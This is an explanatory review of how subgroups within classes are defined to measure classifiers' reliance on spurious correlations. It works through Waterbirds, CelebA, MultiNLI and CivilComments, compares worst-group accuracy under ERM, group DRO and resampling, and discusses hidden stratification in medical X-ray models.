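# Defining Subgroups Within Classes to Test Classifiers for Reliance on Spurious Correlations

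## Why average accuracy hides failures on part of a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled examples and judge it by its average accuracy, the share of held-out test images it classifies correctly. Average accuracy is a fair summary when errors are spread roughly evenly across the data, but often they aren't. A classifier can get nearly all of a class right and still fail on a recognisable part of it, and if that part is small, the failures barely lower the average.

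A common cause of these failures is a spurious correlation, where some property of the input tends to occur with the class label in the training data but does not define the class. For example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network that has learned to detect grass will seem to detect cows until the test images include a cow on sand.

### The Waterbirds task

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* so that they could control such a correlation. They started from an existing collection of bird photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the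 training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background, while the remaining 5% of each class have the opposite background.

The class is the type of bird. The background is the spurious attribute, and the bird's appearance is the core feature, the property that the label is about. Combining each class with each background divides the images into four groups, and this division is called a partition. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups (papers differ on the exact meaning of "majority" and "minority"). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group in the partition.

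Now suppose a classifier gets 99% of the birds right on matching backgrounds and 60% on the rest. In the training proportions its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 94.05\% + 3\% \approx 97\%.$$

Out of a hundred birds, the classifier gets about three wrong, and two of those three are among the five birds on an unusual background. A classifier that used only the background to predict the label would average 95% while getting all five of those birds wrong. The two classifiers differ by about two points in average accuracy, even though the first gets 60% of the birds on unusual backgrounds right and the second gets none.

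These invented figures are close to measured results. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the usual method and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network was 100% accurate on the training images in every group, so training accuracy didn't reveal the failure either.

The 97.3% depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough birds, and Sagawa and colleagues then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the invented classifier above would average 79.5%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) omits the weighting because the training and test groups differ in some of its experiments.

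The table adds some later results to the 2019 figures to show whether newer models still have the problem. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports on a small vision transformer, a newer design than the ResNet. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tests CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, "zero-shot", meaning without any training on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer also tested CLIP, along with Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model that they prompted to ignore the background.

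| Source | Model | Average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | small vision transformer, ordinary training | 90.8% | 67.1% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP, zero-shot | 74.5% | 51.3% |
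| Roder and Schweighofer | CLIP, zero-shot | 60.0% | 31.5% |

The gap appears in every row. The zero-shot rows are harder to interpret because those models never saw the 95% correlation, and a low figure on one group could partly come from confusion about which species count as waterbirds. Tuning also has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got 85.5% on the worst group with ordinary training of a ResNet-50, by trying 50 random settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This method requires knowing which group each validation image belongs to.

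The second running example, CelebA, is a collection of real photographs of celebrity faces, rather than composites, with annotated traits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour is the core feature and gender, as annotated, is the spurious attribute. In the training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The smallest group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the training images, and a group of that size with 41.1% accuracy lowers the average by only half a point.

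### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it looks for the network parameters

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. In words: choose the network with the smallest average loss over all training examples. If the examples fall into $m$ groups, with $n_g$ examples and average loss $L_g(\theta)$ in group $g$, then the same average equals $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Waterbirds on land, 56 of the 4,795 training images, carry a little over 1% of the weight.

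This explains why ERM allows errors in a small group, but not why those errors occur. The bird alone determines the label, so a network that used only the bird could also reach zero loss, and it would perform well on every background.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two explanations in earlier work for why classifiers rely on spurious features. The first is that core features are often imperfect. If some birds are hard to tell apart, the background carries extra information, and the classifier with the best average accuracy has to use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off, in which some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the training distribution. The second is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn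 easily extracted features before harder ones. A blue background is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a bill, though *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) acknowledges that the literature has no canonical definition of "easy".

Nagarajan and colleagues then showed that ERM can fail through two mechanisms even where neither explanation applies, in tasks where the core features completely determine the label and a linear boundary separates the classes.

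One is geometric. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, long training by gradient descent drives it towards the smallest weights that still classify every example with a margin of at least 1. The more examples there are to separate, the larger those weights have to be, as Nagarajan and colleagues observed on images of handwritten digits. Write $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ for the size of the weights that separate all the examples by core features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ for the size that separates just the minority examples. The second number is much smaller, because there are few minority examples. So there is a cheaper solution: put some weight on the background, which takes care of the whole majority at once, and use the core features for the leftovers. For a background feature with values $+1$ and $-1$, they prove that its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

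$$w_{\text{sp}} \ \ge\ 1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

If the ratio under the root is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. As the minority shrinks, this lower bound approaches 1, where swapping the background alone turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The other mechanism depends on the order of events in training. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first updates follow the plain average of the data and increase the background weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of matching examples (at 95%, that factor is 0.9). Later updates can undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the correction is logarithmically slow. To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of matching and mismatched images and duplicated the matching ones until they outnumbered the others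 ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the network trained on the enlarged set still depended more on the spurious feature than one trained on the original set.

A network that uses the background may classify the mismatched training birds correctly by memorising them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this kind of memorisation in linear models. The training set was 1,000 simulated examples in which a shortcut feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and another feature always agreed. Training accuracy reached 100%. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't, because it had fitted the mismatched training examples through their random noise, which new examples don't share. Memorisation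 would also produce the pattern in Waterbirds, where accuracy is perfect in training but 60% on the worst test group.

Information about an image's background can end up in the network's representation of the image, which is the vector of activations it computes, usually in the layer just before the output. The final layer turns this vector into a score for each class. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained a small network to name digits in five colours. When colour and digit were unrelated, images of the same digit had similar representations. When 95% of the training images had the colour that went with their digit, the representations depended heavily on colour, even though the network was not trained to identify colour. The representation can also retain core information. *HSFM* (2026) starts by observing that a pretrained network's representations can remain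 informative even when the ERM classifier does badly on minority groups, which means the final layer is at least partly responsible. Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's vector for an object on a background points in a similar direction to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background separately (the average cosine similarity was 0.82 over 300,000 composite images, where 1 is a perfect match). A classifier, or a researcher looking for groups, can therefore extract information about both the object and the background from the vector.

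### Objectives that use the groups

If the trouble is that ERM weights groups by size, one remedy is to change the weights. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes furthest. Sagawa and colleagues define it as

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

The goal is to choose the network whose worst group has the smallest average loss. The algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each example's update to the network by its group's weight.

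On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM. A large network can fit every training example, and once all the training losses are near zero, group DRO has no worst group left to improve. A strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, and group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

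Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor inversely proportional to its group's size, so that training minimises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g L_g(\theta)$ and every group counts equally. Resampling has a similar effect but changes which examples are used in training. One version draws examples from each group with equal probability. Another, subsampling, discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 training images and discards more than 4,500.

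Subsampling performs well even though it discards training data. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it scored 89.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO, though these differences are mostly within the noise. (Sagawa and colleagues had found group DRO ahead of reweighting there, 91.4% to 88.0%.) Memorisation is again part of the reason. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that subsampling the majority works in networks large enough to fit all their training data, but giving the minority more weight does not. The extra weight does not stop a network from memorising the few minority examples, whereas subsampling removes the correlation that made the background useful.

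### Somebody has to draw the groups

All of these methods, and worst-group accuracy itself, require the groups to be defined in advance. The invented classifier is 99% accurate on birds with matching backgrounds and 60% accurate on the rest. If the birds are grouped by class alone, with backgrounds in the training proportions, its worst-group accuracy is 97%. If they are grouped by both class and background, it is 60%, even though the predictions are the same. Splitting the groups further, by species or lighting, may lower the figure but can't raise it, because a group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part must do as badly as the whole. If every image were its own group, any classifier that made a single mistake would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

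A worst-group accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which attributes define the groups and how finely they divide the data. For Waterbirds, the groups were easy to choose because the researchers who defined them had pasted in the backgrounds themselves. For CelebA, they picked one of many annotated traits, based on what they already knew about spurious associations with gender. Most datasets don't label the attribute that matters, and often nobody knows what it is. An algorithm then has to propose groups from the classifier's mistakes or its representations, and researchers have to decide which partition to use and what reason they have to trust it.

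## Groups defined by the class label and a recorded attribute

The standard way to draw groups needs a dataset in which somebody has recorded the spurious attribute of every example. Each pair of a class and an attribute value then makes one group. If $y$ is an example's class, from a set $\mathcal{Y}$, and $a$ is its attribute value, from a set $\mathcal{A}$, then its group and the total number of groups are

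$$g = (y, a), \qquad m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|.$$

Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. Each example belongs to exactly one group, and each group contains examples from only one class.

This partition comes from the paper in which Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds. Earlier work on group DRO had used whole classes or data sources as the groups. Sagawa and colleagues instead built the groups from prior knowledge of a spurious correlation, because they expected a model that had learned it to do badly on groups where the correlation does not hold. They assume that every training example has a group label, but the model never receives this label as an input, in training or at test time.

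The partition also determines which changes in the data a worst-group figure covers. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues consider every test distribution of the form

$$Q = \sum_{g} q_g P_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

In these mixtures, the groups may occur in any proportions, but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. For Waterbirds, the mixtures include a test set in which every waterbird is on land. They don't include a test set of waterbirds photographed at night, because reweighting the four groups can't produce such images.

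*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes in both running examples, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same training counts for Waterbirds.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
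| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

When researchers call landbirds on water a minority group in Waterbirds, they mean in the training set, because the test set is balanced by background. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues had to use existing photographs, and the test set has only 180 blond men.

### Three meanings of "minority"

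Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, noted that earlier work had no formal definition of a minority group, and proposed one based on size. A group is a minority if it has far fewer examples than the average group:

$$|g| \ \ll\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|\,|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{h} |h|.$$

Any other group is a majority. The average group has 1,199 training images in Waterbirds and 40,693 in CelebA. They don't give a number for $\ll$, but they treat landbirds on water, at 0.15 times the average size, as under-represented and list blond women, at 0.56 times the average, among the "highest-represented" groups, so the cut-off is somewhere between the two.

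A minority group can also be defined by its share of its own class, $P(a \mid y)$. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* to extend their analysis to many classes. They write $a^*(y)$ for the most common attribute value in class $y$ and treat members of the class with any other value as the minority.

In the remaining reading, minority examples are those that go against the correlation. If there are two classes and two attribute values, numbered so that the values that usually occur together match, these are the examples with $a \ne y$. Garg and colleagues define minorities this way in the two-class case, as did Sagawa and colleagues in their 2020 study of overparameterized networks. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) uses both "minority groups" and "worst groups" for the groups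 where the correlation doesn't hold. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use more specific terms in *Learning from Failure*, calling examples bias-aligned if a rule based on the spurious attribute classifies them correctly and bias-conflicting if it doesn't.

The training counts give these results:

| Group | Size relative to average group | Share of its class | Relation to the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
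| Landbirds on land | 2.92 | 95.0% | aligned |
| Landbirds on water | 0.15 | 5.0% | conflicting |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.05 | 5.0% | conflicting |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.88 | 95.0% | aligned |
| Non-blond women | 1.76 | 51.7% | conflicting |
| Non-blond men | 1.64 | 48.3% | aligned |
| Blond women | 0.56 | 94.3% | aligned |
| Blond men | 0.03 | 5.7% | conflicting |

The definitions nearly agree on Waterbirds. They may disagree only about waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned and make up 95% of their class but form a smaller group than average because waterbirds are only 23% of the training set. Whether this group is a minority by size depends on how much smaller $\ll$ is taken to mean.

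The definitions identify different minority groups on CelebA. Non-blond women are bias-conflicting, but they are also the largest group in the dataset. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists them as a minority group alongside blond men, while acknowledging that blond men are far fewer. Garg and colleagues' definition for many classes, if applied to CelebA, would instead make men the minority of the non-blond class, because 51.7% of non-blond people are female and 48.3% are male.

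The largest group can conflict with the correlation, because even a large group can be smaller than it would be if the class and attribute were unrelated. Women are 58% of the CelebA training set. If hair colour and gender were unrelated, women would also be 58% of the non-blond people, or 80,419. The actual number is 8,790 lower. Blond men are also 8,790 below their expected number of 10,177, while blond women and non-blond men are each 8,790 above theirs. In a two-by-two table with fixed totals, the four differences always have the same size, so any correlation produces one conflicting group in each class, however common that group is. The shortfall is 11% of the expected number of non-blond women and 86% of the expected number of blond men.

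Much of the theory avoids this problem because it assumes balanced classes. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(y)}.$$

If the two classes are equally common, and the correlation is equally strong in both, then $P(a)$ and $P(y)$ are both one half and cancel. An attribute value is then rare in a class exactly when the class is rare among examples with that value. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) uses this argument to prove that, for coloured digits, if all the aligned images form one group and all the conflicting images another, each group contains the two classes in equal numbers. With 1,000 images and a 90% correlation, the four class-attribute groups have 450, 50, 50 and 450 images, and all three definitions select the two groups of 50. *Let Samples Speak* analyses a model of this kind and correctly describes its minority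 groups as both bias-conflicting and small. In Waterbirds, the classes are unequal in size, and landbirds on water are 5% of landbirds but 15% of the birds on water. In CelebA, non-blond women are 52% of non-blond people and 76% of women.

Another difficulty with applying "bias-conflicting" to CelebA is that someone has to specify the rule that predicts hair color from gender. Nam and colleagues require the spurious attribute to nearly determine the label, $H(y \mid a) \approx 0$, where the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the label remains once the attribute is known. Knowing the background reduces the entropy of the label from 0.78 bits to 0.24 in the Waterbirds training set, but knowing the gender reduces it only from 0.61 to 0.52 in CelebA. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images, whereas the rule "women are blond and men are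 not" is right on only 55% of CelebA. Because three quarters of the women aren't blond, the most accurate rule based on gender alone predicts "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. Under that rule, non-blond women are bias-aligned and blond women are bias-conflicting.

Non-blond women in CelebA are therefore "conflicting" in a much weaker sense than waterbirds on land are. Gender can still be harmful, because a network can use it as one clue among several and require less evidence of blond hair to classify a woman as blond than to classify a man as blond.

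An experiment in *Just Train Twice* suggests that the choice of definition matters. The paper proposes a training method that doesn't use group labels, and compares it with a baseline that uses the true group labels to give extra weight to all bias-conflicting examples. The baseline's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from each of the four groups with equal probability, they got 88.0% and 83.3%. The two papers tuned their models separately, so the exact gaps don't mean much, but the 26-point difference on CelebA is probably too large for tuning alone to explain. A likely reason is that 98% of the 73,016 bias-conflicting images in CelebA are of non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset, so almost all the extra weight went to that group. As *Just Train Twice* points out,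 bias-conflicting groups needn't be the smallest groups or the ones with the worst accuracy.

The terms are clearest if "minority group" means a group that is rare within its class and "bias-conflicting" means contrary to the correlation. CelebA then has only one minority group, blond men, because the non-blond class is split too evenly between men and women to have one.

### More classes and more attribute values

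In MultiNLI, a common test for language models, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used a negation when asked for a contradiction, so negation words are a spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues split each of the three classes by whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains one of these words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

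The class-by-attribute partition applies to MultiNLI unchanged, but the condition $a \ne y$ doesn't, because there are three labels and only two attribute values. For this reason *Just Train Twice* leaves MultiNLI out of its comparison of aligned and conflicting examples. One can still identify groups that are smaller than they would be if label and attribute were independent. The share-of-class definition is less helpful, because negation words can be rare in every class and still be much more common in contradictions than in the other two. Contradictions with a negation would then count as a minority group, even though a classifier relying on the shortcut would get them right.

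The number of conflicting groups grows quickly with the number of classes when each class has its own usual attribute value. Ten digits, each with its own usual colour, make 100 groups, 10 aligned and 90 conflicting. Nam and colleagues train on coloured digits with up to 99.5% of the images aligned. At that level, a training set of 60,000 images has 300 conflicting ones, about three per group, which is too few for reliable estimates about any single group.

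Researchers often respond by pooling groups. Nam and colleagues report one accuracy over all the bias-conflicting test images. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) does something similar in its theoretical analysis. It codes both $y$ and $a$ as $\pm 1$ and defines an example's group by the product $y \cdot a$, so there are only two groups, each containing both classes. The paper measures imbalance by the ratio of their sizes. This ratio is 19 to 1 for Waterbirds but only 1.2 to 1 for CelebA, where non-blond women and blond men end up in the same group, so the measure barely reflects the shortage of blond men.

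Pooling also hides errors. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on the pooled conflicting group in the Waterbirds test set is about 83%, because that group has 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds.

### Several attributes at once, and empty groups

With $k$ yes-or-no attributes and $C$ classes, the full partition has $C \cdot 2^k$ groups. Sagawa and colleagues partitioned CelebA this way using five attributes, which gave 64 groups averaging about 2,500 training images each. Ten attributes would divide the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds into 2,048 groups averaging about two images each.

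CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that people have marked as toxic or not. It also records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Combining every set of identities with the two classes would make 512 groups, so researchers commonly use 16 instead, one for each identity in each class, as *Just Train Twice* describes. These groups don't partition the data, because a comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to none. A classifier could also do badly on comments that mention two particular identities together without scoring low on either identity's group.

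*Just Train Twice* reports the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on all 16 groups. Accuracy ranges from 57.4% to 74.6% on the toxic groups and from 74.6% to 96.3% on the non-toxic groups, so the class accounts for much of the variation. The identity mentioned also matters. Accuracy is lowest on toxic comments that mention Christians and highest on non-toxic comments that mention them, as expected if the classifier treated such a mention as a sign that a comment is harmless.

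Some combinations of class and attribute may not occur in the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example with handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all the remaining images are white. Ten digits and two colours make 20 groups, and nine of them, the red digits from one to nine, are empty. Neither group of zeros is a minority within its class, yet a classifier that recognises zeros by their colour would miss the white ones and would also label a red seven as a zero.

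An empty group counts as a minority under every definition, but it has no accuracy to report and no loss for group DRO to minimise, and a weight inversely proportional to its size would be infinite. If the group is empty only in the training set, researchers can still collect or construct test examples for it. If it is also empty in the test set, worst-group accuracy covers only the remaining groups and can be misleadingly high. Groups proposed by an algorithm can also be empty. The method in *Let Samples Speak* splits each class into a majority and a minority. If either is empty, the method can't estimate what the class would look like without the spurious feature, so it excludes that class from this step.

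### Attributes measured on a scale

Object size, brightness and watermark strength vary continuously, so using them in this partition requires someone to choose where to divide the scale. Delzer and Bender state that they convert continuous attributes into yes-or-no labels and, for properties such as colour or size, choose arbitrarily which value gets the label 1. In one of their tests, they add a watermark to every CelebA face and make it bolder on most of the smiling ones. Defining a group with "bold" watermarks then requires deciding how strong a watermark must be to count as bold.

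The choice of which value to call 1 only changes the names of the groups. The position of the cut matters more, as an invented example shows. A class has 1,000 test images. In 100 of them the object is tiny, and the classifier gets 50% right. In another 200 it is small, and accuracy is 80%. In the remaining 700 it is large, and accuracy is 98%. If "small" means only the tiny objects, the worst group has an accuracy of 50%. If it also includes the next 200, the worst group has

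$$\frac{100 \times 50\% + 200 \times 80\%}{300} = 70\%.$$

The classifier and the images are the same. More cuts would show the trend better but make the groups smaller, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

### What the partition assumes

The partition requires an attribute with discrete values, and somebody must know which attribute to record. For MultiNLI, that attribute is negation, which earlier studies of how people write contradictions had already identified. The partition also usually covers only one attribute at a time. Delzer and Bender consider a single spurious attribute in each experiment, although they note that several can be active at once.

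The recorded attribute also has to be correct. Labels that come from a rule are easy to produce but imprecise. For the task of checking claims against evidence, *Outlier-Aware Training* gives "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage" as an example of a claim with a negation. The claim contains none of the four words that Sagawa and colleagues search for in MultiNLI, so their rule would label it as having no negation. If a classifier relied on "not", its mistakes on such claims would then be counted in the group that is supposed to contain no negation.

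Mistakes in the class labels move examples between groups too. A table of species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as water birds. All three are songbirds that live on land. Their names all contain the letters "tern", so an automatic search for terns may be to blame, though that is a guess. If a copy of Waterbirds has the same labels, a towhee in a forest belongs to the group "waterbirds on land", and a classifier that correctly calls it a landbird loses a point on the group that most often decides the result. (Errors in group labels also affect training, which is a separate matter.)

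The hardest assumption to check is that the model uses the recorded attribute, which a correlation in the data doesn't guarantee. Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping which of two correlated attributes a network was trained to name. They trained networks on coloured digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for that digit, and tested them on a set where every combination of digit and colour was equally common. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, compared with 100%. They found the same pattern with photographs of objects degraded by different types of corruption, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.7% for naming the object but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for naming the type of corruption. They call the harmful correlations "malignant" and the others "benign",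 and conclude that a correlation does harm only when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the intended one.

A model with high worst-group accuracy may be using the core feature, or it may be using another shortcut that nobody recorded. A shortcut spread evenly over the recorded groups would lower the accuracy of each by a similar small amount.

The recorded attribute can differ from the one the model uses, as long as the two are closely related. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing gender with the annotation "Wearing Lipstick" and adding four attributes they considered irrelevant: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. They trained with group DRO on the resulting 64 groups and measured accuracy on the original four. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained on groups defined by gender and 37.8% with ordinary training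 under the same penalty on large weights. Using lipstick recovered most of the benefit, but it is an unusually good proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities, and most datasets won't have an annotation that close to the attribute that matters.

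## Unlabelled subclasses that are rare or hard

The partition by class and attribute only works if somebody has recorded the attribute. A "lung cancer" label may cover solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge, with no record of which patient has which. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subclasses and a classifier's accuracy differs between them.

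Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a formal version. Each example has a known class $y$ and an unknown subclass $z$, and the subclass determines the class. A classifier $f$ is then judged by its accuracy on the worst subclass,

$$\min_{c}\ P\big(f(x) = y \mid z = c\big).$$

This is worst-group accuracy with the subclasses as groups. The four groups of Waterbirds fit the definition, because each one, such as "waterbird on land", belongs to a single class. These groups are defined partly by background, which is an attribute that both classes share. A subclass can also be defined by an attribute found in only one class. For example, dolphins are a subclass of marine mammals, and no other class contains them.

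Recording more attributes helps only if they are related to the classifier's failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging don't always match the metadata that developers have. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), dividing the data by recorded categories also misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, which clinical logs don't include.

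### What Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found

Three methods have been tried for finding unlabelled subclasses. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly, which misses any subclass they leave out. In error auditing, a person looks through a model's mistakes for a recognisable kind of image. This needs no list, but the person can overlook a rare subclass. In the third method, an algorithm searches for subclasses, usually by clustering, but a person still has to inspect the subclasses it proposes.

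They started with CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes and used the subclass labels only to break down its accuracy. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points lower than on its class as a whole. To check how much of the spread was due to chance, they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, and the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average. Rarity can't explain these gaps, because all the subclasses were the same size.

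In hospital data, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but only 91.1% of the cervical fractures (13% of all fractures) and 90.0% of those a radiologist described as subtle (6%). Subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer (5%), and the network found 95.7% of them, but this figure is imprecise because there were only 29 cases.

Size was an even worse guide in MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, while the signs of joint disease are faint. The labels for joint disease were also poor,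 with only 60% of cases labelled "abnormal".

The best-known result concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took an existing network trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not, and 80% had a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. (If all three figures came from the same mix of images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91. A share of drains nearer 60% would fit better.)

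Patients with a drain have already had treatment, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

### Three causes of a low subgroup score

The obvious explanation is that the network had learned to detect drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noted another possibility, that the cases without a drain might be harder because small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them.

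Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, collected data that help to separate these explanations. They recorded whether a chest tube was present in 677 X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side and 2,302 without pneumothorax, and they also recorded the size of each pneumothorax. One of their networks had an AUC of 0.767 on cases with a tube and 0.601 on cases without. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two groups had similar size distributions, with about 40% of pneumothoraces smaller than 1 cm in each.

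The X-rays without pneumothorax provide stronger evidence. In every size category, the AUC fell as the share of these control images with a tube increased. The pneumothorax images stayed the same, so harder pneumothoraces can't explain the drop. A network that used tubes as a sign of pneumothorax would produce this pattern, because it would give high scores to controls with tubes. Patients with tubes are probably sicker in other ways too, so the tubes may not fully explain the drop.

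Rueckel and colleagues also trained a network on images in which people had outlined the collapsed lung, and its AUC was 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without. It also used X-rays from additional hospitals, so the outlines may not be the only reason for this result. Other networks do well on X-rays without drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded X-rays with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, tested a commercial network on several subgroups, including one defined by the presence of a drain. Its performance in each was statistically non-inferior to its performance on the whole test set. These studies used different X-rays, but they make it unlikely that networks are generally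 unable to detect a pneumothorax when there is no drain.

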